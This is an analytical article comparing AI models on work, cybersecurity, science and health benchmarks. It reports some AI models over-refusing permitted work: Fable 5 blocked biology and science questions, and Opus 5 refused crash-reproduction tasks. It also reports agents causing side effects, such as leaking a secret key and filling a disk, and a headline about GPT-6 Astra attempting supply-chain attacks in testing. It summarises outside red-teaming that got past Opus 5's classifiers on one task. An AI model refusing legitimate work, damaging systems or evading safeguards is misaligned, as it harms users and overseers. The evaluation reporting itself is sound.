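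A strict scoring rule can also make two models look further apart. In the OSWorld 2.0 paper, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% with partial credit, a ratio of 1.1. Counting only fully completed tasks, they scored 20.6% and 13.0%, a ratio of 1.6. Opus 5's leads over Fable 5 on AutomationBench and OSWorld 2.0 therefore can't show which kind of work it improved at more.

| Test | What earns credit | What decides |
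|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Better work than another model's | AI judges |
| AA-Briefcase | Criteria met, plus better analysis and presentation than another model's | AI judges |
| AutomationBench | Every check passed | A program |
| OSWorld 2.0, as Anthropic reports it | Share of checkpoints passed | Mostly a program |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Every criterion met | An AI judge |

The best rule depends on the work. An unattended process that updates customer records needs to be completely right, so AutomationBench's rule suits it well. A lawyer who reviews every memo may be happy with one that meets 53 of 56 criteria, unless one of the missing three decides the case. Neither the strict rule nor the average reflects which criterion the model missed.

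Artificial Analysis now runs its own version of the legal test, in which a task scores zero if the work contains a serious invented claim about the case, however many criteria it meets. The rule reflects Harvey's earlier finding that when two answers were otherwise thorough, such inventions were a main reason human experts preferred the other answer.

### The reliability of AI judges

Experts often disagree when they judge office work. In the original GDPval, two human experts agreed in 71% of comparisons. OpenAI also trained an automated judge, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues did not consider it a full substitute for human grading, which they still recommended. Artificial Analysis uses different judges, so the 66% figure does not apply to them.

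Random mistakes by a judge cannot explain Opus 5's lead, because they pull win rates towards 50%. If one model's work is better on 75% of tasks and the judge picks the wrong side 15% of the time, the measured win rate would be 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15, or 67.5%. Such mistakes would make the published gap smaller than the real one.

Shared bias is a bigger problem, because judges might all prefer longer documents, a familiar style, or work from their own model family. The evidence on style is fairly reassuring. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that when correct answers are available, rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy. But many GDPval tasks, such as the stage plan, have no single correct answer, so the finding may not fully apply to them.

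Using three judges from different companies limits the effect of any judge's bias towards its own model family. If one of the three were a Claude model that favored Opus 5 over Sol by an extra ten percentage points, Opus 5's overall win rate would rise by about three points. Removing that effect would cut its lead over Sol from 125 Elo points to about 100. Such bias would affect the comparison with Fable 5 less, because both are Claude models. Artificial Analysis tested its panel for the legal benchmark and found minimal bias towards the judges' own families, but that panel uses different models.

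The strongest evidence for the overall result is AutomationBench, where Opus 5 leads by a wide margin and a program does all the marking. On OSWorld 2.0, AI judgment accounts for only about 12% of the available credit. The AI judges may be wrong about the size of Opus 5's lead, but their scores aren't the only evidence of it.

### What the tests leave out

Most jobs involve finding out what the client wants, but GDPval puts all the necessary context in the request. It also excludes tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, using confidential personal data or working in a company's own software. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

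The other tests only partly fill this gap. In AA-Briefcase, requirements are hidden in the files, and the model can't ask about them. OSWorld 2.0 has a simulated user who can answer questions, but knowing when to ask is a central difficulty in only six of its 108 tasks. A model that makes a reasonable guess may therefore do better in these tests than it would with a client who expected to be asked.

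The scores also leave out the time people spend checking the work. In OpenAI's study, the average GDPval task took a professional 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's version took 109. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times as fast as a person. But only 39% of its documents beat the human's. If the professional reviewed each one and redid the rest from scratch, the time per task was

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

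The time saved was about 11%. A model whose work always passed would cut the total to about 114 minutes, most of it spent on review. Opus 5 is much stronger than GPT-5, but it has no published win rate against GDPval's human experts, so it is unknown where it falls between GPT-5 and a model that always passes. A better model might also need less checking, which would save more time.

GDPval-AA also does not account for how serious a mistake is. A loss counts the same whether the document has an ugly table or recommends something illegal. In the original study, experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing documents considered most of them usable or even better than the human's, but rated about 3% as catastrophic. The Elo rating does not measure whether Opus 5 makes catastrophic errors more or less often than Fable 5.

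An agent can also cause damage while completing a task. In the OSWorld 2.0 paper's safety checks, one agent could publish a project but expose a secret access key in the process. Another noticed that the computer had only 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. Both cases involved earlier models. The paper reports such side effects separately from the headline score, so Opus 5's headline score would not reflect them either.

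### Results for later models

Newer models have since passed Opus 5 on the paid-work tasks in GDPval and the longer projects in AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis has changed how it calculates both ratings, so the figures below can be compared between models in the same column but not with the figures from July.

| Model | GDPval-AA v2.1 | AA-Briefcase v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | 1796 |
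| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1857 | 1729 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | 1672 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | 1811 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | 1781 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1767 | 1669 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1730 | 1653 |

The top three models on GDPval-AA are within ten points of one another, and each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so their order is not reliable. AA-Briefcase separates them better. Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Opus 5.5 on the shorter GDPval-AA tasks but trails it by 124 points on AA-Briefcase, where tasks involve thousands of files. Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic's mid-sized line, has the highest AA-Briefcase rating. No OpenAI model is in the top fifteen on either test.

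The Fable line also regained its lead over Opus 5 with Fable 5.1, which was released in September and is ahead by 37 points on GDPval-AA and 16 on AA-Briefcase. The change is larger on OSWorld 2.0. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists partial-credit scores of 77.9% for Fable 5.1, 72.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 70.6% for Opus 5.

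## Cybersecurity: close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws, behind at exploiting them

At launch, Anthropic said that Opus 5 remained behind Mythos 5 in biology research and offensive cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own security tests, Opus 5 was almost level with Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but clearly behind at building attacks from them. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and found the two models about equally capable. Customers can use less of Opus 5's capability than these results suggest, because its classifiers block much of the work the tests involve.

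### From a crash to a working attack

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a program. Many are mistakes in handling memory, where an unusual file makes the program read or write in the wrong place, which usually crashes it. A file that reliably causes the crash is a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real, and developers use it to reproduce the problem and check their fix.

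An exploit makes the program do what an attacker wants, such as run the attacker's code or reveal a private file. This is usually much harder than causing a crash. Modern software keeps its data at unpredictable addresses and confines risky code to a sandbox, a restricted area with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker may have to combine several small gains to get past these defenses, and many flaws are too limited to exploit.

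In an earlier study, Anthropic counted an exploit only if it read a secret the sandbox should have protected and failed on the repaired version of the program. Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that came before Mythos 5, produced eight such exploits in about 12 hours, and Opus 4.8 produced two.

Finding flaws is also harder to measure than exploiting them. When Epoch AI reviewed Mythos Preview, it saw a clear jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but could not tell how much the model had improved at finding them. No benchmark for finding flaws in source code could still distinguish the best models from one another.

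Anthropic says it chose not to train Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and it attributes Opus 5's progress to better general ability. It ran the tests below with all safeguards off and compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions. The results therefore measure what the models can do rather than what the public can use.

| Test | Result counted | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
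|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with at least a crash | 79.4% | 80% | 38.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Complete exploits | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| Firefox 147 | Trials with at least partial control | 87.2% | 90.0% | 68.8% |
| Firefox 147 | Trials with a complete exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits | 99 | 132 | 2 |
| CyScenarioBench | Average solve rate | 33.7% | 47.0% | 24.4% |

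A low score on exploiting flaws can be useful to Anthropic, because a model with weaker attack skills is easier to release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* notes that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June because the Trump administration was concerned about foreign nationals using them, though the restrictions were temporary. This incentive makes outside tests more valuable, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic held the scores down.

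### OSS-Fuzz: the same reach, fewer exploits

Anthropic built its OSS-Fuzz test from a Google project of the same name, which feeds unusual inputs to widely used open-source programs in search of crashes. The test covers about 830 entry points from 228 open-source projects. An entry point is a place where Google's project feeds data into a program. The model gets an entry point, with no hint about where a flaw might be, and has to find one and take it as far towards an attack as it can. A crash scores 0.2, greater control over the program's memory scores more, and taking over what the program does next scores 1.0.

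Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored above zero on almost the same share of targets. The difference was 0.6 percentage points, or about five of the 830 targets. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities.

That is reasonable for this test, but the measure is coarse. Any crash counts, so a model gets the same credit for finding a shallow flaw as for finding one that experts have missed for years. Anthropic also chose entry points with known crashes, where flaws may be easier to find than in randomly chosen software. Mythos 5 could be better at finding subtle flaws without scoring on more targets.

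The models differed much more on exploits. Opus 5 completed 4, and Mythos 5 completed 13. Opus 5 came close on six other targets, with a grade of 0.8. Complete exploits were rare for both models, at about 0.6% of the targets where Opus 5 scored and about 2% of those where Mythos 5 did.

With so few successes, luck could explain some of the gap. If both models were equally likely to produce each of the 17 exploits, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about 5% of the time. The result suggests that Mythos 5 is better at producing exploits, but it would be weak evidence without the other tests.

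### Firefox 147: a gap at the last step

The Firefox test gives much stronger evidence. Anthropic developed it with Mozilla, whose Firefox 148 release fixed the flaws used in the test. The model receives 50 categories of crashes found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and must build an exploit that copies a secret file. Five trials start from each category, for 250 in all. Partial control of the program earns half a point, and a working exploit earns one.

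Opus 5 got at least partial control in 218 trials and Mythos 5 in 225. The difference appears after that. The share of those trials that ended in a complete exploit was

Opus 5: 131 / 218 ≈ 60%

Mythos 5: 221 / 225 ≈ 98%

Opus 4.8: 22 / 172 ≈ 13%

Once Mythos 5 had a foothold, it almost always completed the exploit, while Opus 5 failed to in two cases out of five. Opus 5 still did much better than Opus 4.8.

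This test gives the model the crashes at the start, so it can't show how well the model finds vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reads the result as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding them. The partial-control scores show that the two models are about equally good at the early part of building an exploit. OSS-Fuzz is the only test in the table that directly supports the claim about finding flaws.

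In the Firefox test, the model can look through the available crashes and choose the most promising, so several trials may have used the same flaw. The percentages therefore don't mean that Opus 5 could exploit half of the browser's flaws. These exploits also wouldn't be enough to take over someone's computer, because the test runs only Firefox's JavaScript engine, which executes the code in web pages, and leaves out the browser's process sandbox and other layers of defense.

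### ExploitBench and ExploitGym: smaller gaps with more guidance

ExploitBench comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. The benchmark covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, which shows where the flaw is. Programs then check how many of 16 steps towards a full exploit the model has completed.

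These steps can distinguish models that would score the same on a test of whether they can cause a crash. In earlier runs of this benchmark, Anthropic found that every model could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress inside V8's sandbox.

Anthropic ran five trials per flaw under each of two conditions, for 410 attempts per model. The model worked without interruption in one condition, and in the other the harness prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early. Opus 5 produced a complete exploit in 24% of all attempts and Mythos 5 in 32%. Opus 5 averaged 10.14 steps with the reminders and 9.62 without them, so it sometimes gave up while it still had useful things to try. Mythos 5 averaged 10.80 steps with the reminders.

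Opus 5's deficit is much smaller here than on OSS-Fuzz. One possible reason is the amount of guidance the model gets.

| Test | What the model starts with | Opus 5's complete exploits as a share of Mythos 5's |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A specific flaw and its patch | 75% |
| Firefox 147 | A collection of crashes to choose from | 59% |
| OSS-Fuzz | An entry point and no information about a flaw | 31% |

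Opus 5 falls further behind Mythos 5 as it has to make more decisions itself, so part of Mythos 5's advantage may be in judging which flaws are worth pursuing. Three tests are too few to establish this, and they use different software and defenses. The OSS-Fuzz figure also rests on only four successes.

Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, compared with two for Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's account of the model's training is right, leaving out cyber tasks did little to hold this skill back. That isn't too surprising, since building an exploit draws on the same skills as difficult debugging, such as reading low-level code and working out what a program does with its memory.

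ExploitGym is a larger test of the same kind, with 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Academic researchers developed it with researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic published the results only as a chart, without exact figures. It describes Opus 5 as a substantial improvement over Opus 4.8 and as "approaching Mythos 5" when each attempt has a two-hour limit.

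Anthropic also ran ExploitGym with a six-hour limit but makes no similar claim for those runs. Mythos 5 may gain more from the extra time. Mowshowitz saw that pattern in many of Anthropic's other tests, with Opus 5 doing better on small budgets and Mythos 5 usually moving slightly ahead on large ones.

To succeed on ExploitGym, a model must capture a secret through the intended flaw. Capturing the secret is easy to verify, but each model judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. A lenient model could therefore get credit for exploits that a stricter one would reject.

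### CyScenarioBench: planning a whole operation

CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a long attack with many dependent steps. The security company Irregular built it from scenarios based on real incidents and keeps the tasks private. The simulated networks include monitoring that responds to the model's actions and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are about security. A model has to choose between routes, stay within the rules of the scenario and recover when something fails.

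Opus 5 solved 33.7% on average, closer to Opus 4.8 at 24.4% than to Mythos 5 at 47.0%. But Anthropic ran only nine of the benchmark's challenges, so the 13.3-point gap with Mythos 5 equals little more than one challenge. A different choice of nine could change it considerably.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-5.6 Sol an average of 27% on the benchmark. That would put Sol between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the comparison is loose because Anthropic ran a smaller set of challenges.

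### The UK institute's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. The institute's researchers describe these ranges as chains of linked attack steps that begin once the attacker has access to the network. The institute gave Opus 5 up to 100 million tokens per attempt on each range.

| Range | Simulated target | Opus 5 | Mythos models |
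|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network | Completed in 8 of 10 attempts | Comparable |
| Doing Life | Similar network with basic defenses | Best attempt reached step 22 of 23 | Best attempts reached step 21 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Best attempts reached 3 of 5 goals | Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts; Mythos 5 never did |

No model had completed Doing Life at that time, and Opus 5's best attempt was the furthest yet. On average, however, it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview because it got through the later stages less consistently. On Cooling Tower, Opus 5's average was higher than Mythos 5's but lower than Mythos Preview's.

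The UK institute concluded that the three models were similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security. This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's launch post, which says that evaluations "alongside private-sector and government partners" found Opus 5 behind Mythos 5 in offensive cybersecurity. The institute's results are the only government results in the cyber chapter of the system card, and they don't show Opus 5 behind overall. The evidence that it is behind comes from tests Anthropic ran itself, including those on Irregular's benchmark.

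### Why Opus 5 can match Mythos 5 on networks

The network tests and the exploit tests measure partly different skills. The institute's ranges contain weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to notice these weaknesses and combine them in the right order, which takes planning and patience but may not require a new exploit for a browser engine.

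Opus 5 can therefore match Mythos 5 on a network full of such openings and still do worse when it has to exploit a single well-defended program. It completed a long chain of steps on The Last Ones in eight out of ten attempts, which is evidence against Mowshowitz's view that it can't string unrelated exploits together without help. His view might still hold on harder networks, where the links between steps are less obvious.

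CyScenarioBench fits this explanation less well. Mythos 5 did clearly better on it, even though it also tests long operations across a network. The monitoring may be part of the reason, because it reacts to mistakes that would have no consequences on the institute's ranges. Chance may also play a part, since nine challenges and ten attempts are both small samples. If Opus 5 completed 8 out of 10 attempts, its true success rate on that range could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so a sizable difference between the models could easily go unnoticed.

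The institute also tested an early snapshot of Opus 5, so the released model may be somewhat better or worse. It names several other limits:

- The ranges are small and lack many of the defensive tools that real companies have.
- Nobody defends the network. The system records suspicious activity, but no one acts on it.
- The model receives a starting point and an objective, so it doesn't have to choose a target or get in from outside.
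- The results on Cooling Tower support no strong conclusion about attacks on industrial systems.
- A larger token budget would probably have improved the results.

The last of these means the scores may understate what Opus 5 can do. Most of the others make the task easier than a real attack. The ranges show that the model can move through a weak network by itself, but not whether it could do so while a company's security staff were watching.

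### What customers can use

Opus 5's public classifiers block searches for flaws in compiled programs, exploit building, and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points). Fable 5's classifiers also block searches for flaws in source code, which Opus 5's allow.

Both models use the same two-stage system. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity on every request, and a separate language model reviews anything that looks suspicious. Anthropic reports that the system catches nearly as many harmful requests on Opus 5 as on Fable 5, so most of the expected 85% drop in interventions should be in ordinary defensive work, such as secure coding and fixing known flaws.

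For many customers, this reverses the ranking in Anthropic's tests and makes Opus 5 more useful than Fable 5 for checking code, even though Opus 5 is less skilled at attacks. Someone who asks Fable 5 to search source code for flaws will probably be blocked or get an answer from Opus 4.8, the usual fallback. Opus 4.8 scored on about half as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 5.

But the 79.4% on OSS-Fuzz overstates what those customers get. A model scores on that test by causing a crash, and the public version of Opus 5 usually refuses to write an input that causes one. The evidence comes from *CyberBench* (2026), a test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Both of its parts use recent flaws in open-source software. In the offensive part, the model must produce a file that crashes a program. In the defensive part, it gets such a file and must repair the code without breaking anything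 else.

In Vals AI's launch results, which Mowshowitz quotes, Opus 5 refused nearly 100% of the offensive part and almost none of the defensive part. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 had refused almost all of Vals AI's cybersecurity questions. Opus 5 is therefore far more useful than Fable 5 for repairing flaws, but hardly different for proving that a flaw exists.

This also matters to defenders, because open-source maintainers receive many reports of supposed flaws, and the quickest way to tell a real flaw from a false alarm is a file that reproduces the crash. Opus 5 can give users a list of suspicious places in the code, but they may have to confirm the flaws by other means.

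In November, Vals AI listed Opus 5 at 65.36% on an updated version of the test, below GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.31% and Kimi K3 at 75.24%. Refusals count as failures, so this ranking reflects safeguards as well as skill. Opus 5 must have passed some offensive tasks, because even with a perfect score on repairs it would have needed about 30% on the offensive part. Answers from a fallback model may have contributed, or the classifiers may have become less strict since July.

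Safeguards can make a large difference to scores. The public version of Opus 5.5 scored 55.36%, while the version for members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security researchers and companies access with fewer restrictions, scored 74.58%. Opus 5 is also available through the program, so professionals who qualify can get much closer to the abilities it showed in Anthropic's tests.

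Anthropic hired outside testers to try to get around the restrictions, using an earlier snapshot of Opus 5. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful tasks, with prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on many other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts per task and also failed. These results are encouraging, but a criminal group could spend far more than 100 hours, and Anthropic doesn't expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust.

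### A harder network in December

OpenAI's next models soon far exceeded the July results. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench in September. In Irregular's tests, it averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, more than twice Sol's result.

On 1 December, the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than the institute's earlier ranges and, unlike them, has no route that the designers planted for the attacker to find. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

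| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two models' cyber capability. That rating applies to models that can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended systems (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*).

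As in the tests of Opus 5, the models had their safeguards off and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error makes the result less reliable, but Sol failed every attempt, so the range was still hard for a leading model from July.

The AI Security Institute's report on Zero Energy covers only OpenAI's models, though its staff expect to test other companies' models in the future. Opus 5 would probably struggle on Zero Energy, because it had not completed Doing Life, which has only basic defenses and a planted route, and it scored much closer to Sol than to GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench.

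## Mathematics, science, health and factual accuracy: mixed results

Opus 5 leads the other Claude models on most of Anthropic's tests of mathematics, biology, chemistry and web search, though often by only a few points. Its results are less favorable in medicine, where it falls behind Mythos 5 once scores are adjusted for answer length, and on factual questions, where it answers more questions correctly than Opus 4.8 but also guesses more often.

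### Mathematics

Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for pre-university students. A gold medal required 29 points. The contest took place in mid-July and the model's knowledge cutoff is in May, so its training data is very unlikely to have included the problems.

Olympiad answers are proofs, which are harder to mark than numerical answers. Anthropic had a model write a marking scheme for each problem and checked the schemes against published solutions. Three other models then judged each proof separately, and a proof counted only if all three accepted it. Opus 5 wrote four proofs per problem without tools, and the panel accepted all 24. Two of the judges were Claude models, which might miss the same errors as Opus 5. But human experts also marked one preselected proof per problem and gave all six full marks. The score is therefore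 credible, but Mowshowitz notes that several other models also got perfect scores.

ArxivMath is closer to research. MathArena, which runs it, turns results from new papers into problems with a single final answer. On the 49 problems from June, Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools, compared with 87.8% for Mythos 5 and 86.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These leads amount to about one and a half and two problems. Sol's score comes from MathArena's own leaderboard, where Opus 4.8 scores lower than it did in Anthropic's runs, so the difference in set-up may account for some of Opus 5's lead over Sol. Tools raised Opus 5's score only to 91.3%.

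Tools made a much bigger difference on RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level math problems from the data company Surge AI. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's chart, Opus 5 scored 60% without tools, compared with 63% for Mythos 5, and 79% with tools, compared with 72%. Each problem is worth four percentage points, so both gaps are smaller than two problems, and a slightly different set of problems could reverse either result.

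### Charts, CAD and the effect of tools

Opus 5 often gains more from tools than Mythos 5 does. The table shows four tests that Anthropic ran on both models, with and without tools. The tools let a model run code and, on the three visual tests, crop images.

| Test | Opus 5 without tools | Opus 5 with tools | Mythos 5 without tools | Mythos 5 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiemannBench: research mathematics | 60% | 79% | 63% | 72% |
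| Chartography: specialized charts | 29.6% | 83.0% | 36.0% | 85.2% |
| BenchCAD: rebuilding machine parts | 0.366 | 0.821 | 0.378 | 0.678 |
| GDP.pdf: professional documents | 83.4% | 85.5% | 81.8% | 87.3% |

Chartography covers 100 unusual kinds of chart, such as wind roses and the survival curves used in medical trials. Tools almost triple Opus 5's score, but they help the other Claude models about as much. Opus 4.8's score rises from 17.0% to 75.0%, a larger gain than Opus 5's. Tools therefore explain Opus 5's high score, but not its lead over Opus 4.8.

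On BenchCAD, Opus 5 does seem to be better at using the tools. The model sees a part from several angles and has to write code that recreates it in three dimensions. The score is

volume shared by the two shapes / total volume the two shapes cover together

A block of the right size that sits a tenth of its length out of place would score 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, and one almost half its length out of place would score about 0.37. Opus 5's averages with and without tools are close to these values, though such averages could also come from a mixture of near-perfect parts and complete failures.

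Opus 5 gains 0.455 from tools, compared with 0.300 for Mythos 5 and 0.244 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the model's ability to check intermediate results visually. The model can draw the part it has built, compare it with the original pictures and correct the code. In the FreeCAD task on Frontier-Bench, Opus 5 worked around a missing tool in a similar way.

Sol appears to be much better at reading the images directly. Mowshowitz lists it at 45% on Chartography and 0.7 on BenchCAD without tools, well ahead of both Claude models. With tools, its BenchCAD score is 0.83, about level with Opus 5. OpenAI ran Sol on all 17,900 parts and Anthropic used a random 1,000, but Anthropic has found that scores on its sample stay within 0.01 of scores on the full set.

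Opus 5 usually gains more from tools than Mythos 5 does, but on GDP.pdf it gains less, leading Mythos 5 without tools and trailing it with them. Overall, the visual test results support using the models with tools.

### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic reports nine life sciences scores. Experts in each field developed many of the tests inside the company, and outsiders can't rerun the ones that are still private.

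| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench, problems human experts solved | 90.1 | 89.0 | 88.5 | 87.5 |
| BioMysteryBench, problems they did not solve | 49.4 | 46.5 | 42.4 | 34.1 |
| SpatialBench: gene activity across a tissue slice | 72.5 | 69.2 | 66.6 | 67.8 |
| SingleCellBench: gene activity in single cells | 60.6 | 59.3 | 58.2 | 56.2 |
| ProteinGym Hard: effects of mutations | 47.7 | 45.8 | 40.0 | 36.6 |
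| Protein design | 42.5 | 41.4 | 32.0 | 21.2 |
| Organic chemistry | 61.6 | 58.9 | 50.4 | 40.6 |
| Extending laboratory protocols | 78.4 | 68.1 | 62.3 | 60.5 |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | 61.1 | 66.7 | 59.6 | 62.3 |

Opus 5 leads Mythos 5 on eight of the nine tests, but seven of those leads are 3.3 points or less. On SingleCellBench, the lead is between two and three of the 195 problems. The consistency of the leads is stronger evidence than any single lead. If the models were equally good and the tests independent, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. The tests overlap, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

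The exception is troubleshooting, where the model has to find and fix errors in a laboratory procedure. Opus 5 scores 5.6 points below Mythos 5 and slightly below Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-sized model. It is far ahead on the related task of extending a published protocol, so the weakness isn't in laboratory methods generally. Scientists have reason to be cautious about relying on Opus 5 to catch mistakes.

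These comparisons use Mythos 5 because Fable 5's safeguards would block much of the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused almost every biology question Vals AI asked it. Fable 5 also refused 42% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, while Opus 5 refused none, according to later Vals AI results quoted by Mowshowitz. Opus 5 was therefore more useful at launch for most customers with biology questions, regardless of any difference in underlying ability.

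### Longer research projects

Anthropic still considers Mythos 5 the stronger model for biology research, mainly because it handles long, open-ended work better. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to GDF-8, which regulates muscle growth, but not to the very similar GDF-11.

Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. In one attempt, it gave up on telling the two targets apart and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced no designs and output nothing for the last eight hours. Both times, the model got stuck checking its own work instead of producing designs.

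Three runs are too few to say how often this happens, and the released model may behave differently. But a test with shared starting material gave a similar, milder result. The models had to predict how RNA sequences would perform and design better ones. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 when both started fresh with a two-hour limit. With 24 hours and eight earlier attempts to learn from, Opus 5 fell slightly behind on all but one measure. It seems to be at least as good as Mythos 5 on short, well-defined problems in biology, but worse at improving on earlier work.

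Artificial Analysis tested the models on CritPt, a collection of research challenges written by physicists. Opus 5 matched Fable 5 but trailed three OpenAI models, including Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra.

Anthropic also compared an earlier version of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on six tasks from AI research.

| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level computing routine | 449× | 431× | Opus 5 |
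| Speed up language-model training, harder version | 14.2× | 8.4× | Opus 5 |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot (score) | 31.3 | 29.6 | Opus 5 |
| Speed up language-model training, easier version | 68.5× | 69.6× | Nearly tied |
| Write a new compiler (complex tests passed) | 80.9% | 85.3% | Mythos 5 |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.68 | 4.51 | Mythos 5 |

Opus 5's clearest win is on the harder training task, which starts from code that is already well optimized. Its speedup there was about 70% larger than Mythos 5's. Its wins on the routine and the robot are only 4% and 6%, and both tasks are scored on each model's best result, so one lucky run could have decided either win.

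On forecasting, Opus 5's error was 26% higher than Mythos 5's. The older Opus 4.7 also had a lower error than Opus 5, at 4.78. Anthropic judges Opus 5 and Mythos 5 comparable in AI research, which is consistent with these mixed results. It bases its safety conclusions mainly on daily use rather than on these results, and in daily use Opus 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

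### Health: the cost of long answers

HealthBench Professional consists of 525 conversations written by physicians, covering clinical advice, documentation and research. An AI judge marks each answer against a list of criteria. Opus 5 scored 73.4%, the best of any Claude model. Anthropic's summary table lists 59.8% because that figure includes a penalty for length.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains the reason for the penalty. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so a model can raise its score by writing more without being more useful to a doctor. OpenAI estimated the size of this effect by running its own models at different levels of wordiness. The adjustment is

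adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, and a shorter one gets a small bonus. Anthropic applied the same method, so reversing the formula gives an estimate of each model's average answer length. The length adjustment lowered Opus 5's score by 13.6 points, which implies that its answers averaged about 6,600 characters, or roughly 1,100 words.

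| Model | Raw score | After the penalty | Implied average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 3,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 60.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.4% | 59.8% | 6,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.3% | 57.4% | 3,000 |

Opus 5's answers were nearly twice as long as Mythos 5's. By OpenAI's estimate, that much extra text should have added about nine points, but Opus 5's raw score was only three points higher. Much of the extra text probably did little to improve the answers.

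The exact penalty is open to dispute because OpenAI derived it from its own models, whose longest listed average answer on this test is about 4,900 characters. A straight-line penalty may be too harsh for answers as long as Opus 5's, since each extra paragraph has fewer criteria left to meet. But the result against Mythos 5 doesn't depend much on the exact rate, since even at a third of the penalty the two models would only be about level.

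The long answers may have been medically correct despite the penalty. They could suit a patient who wants a full explanation, but a doctor between appointments has to find the important sentence in 1,100 words. Anthropic ran the test without special instructions, so asking for a short answer might help, although Opus 5 would probably lose some of the points it earned with longer answers. Anthropic doesn't report how the model scores when told to be brief.

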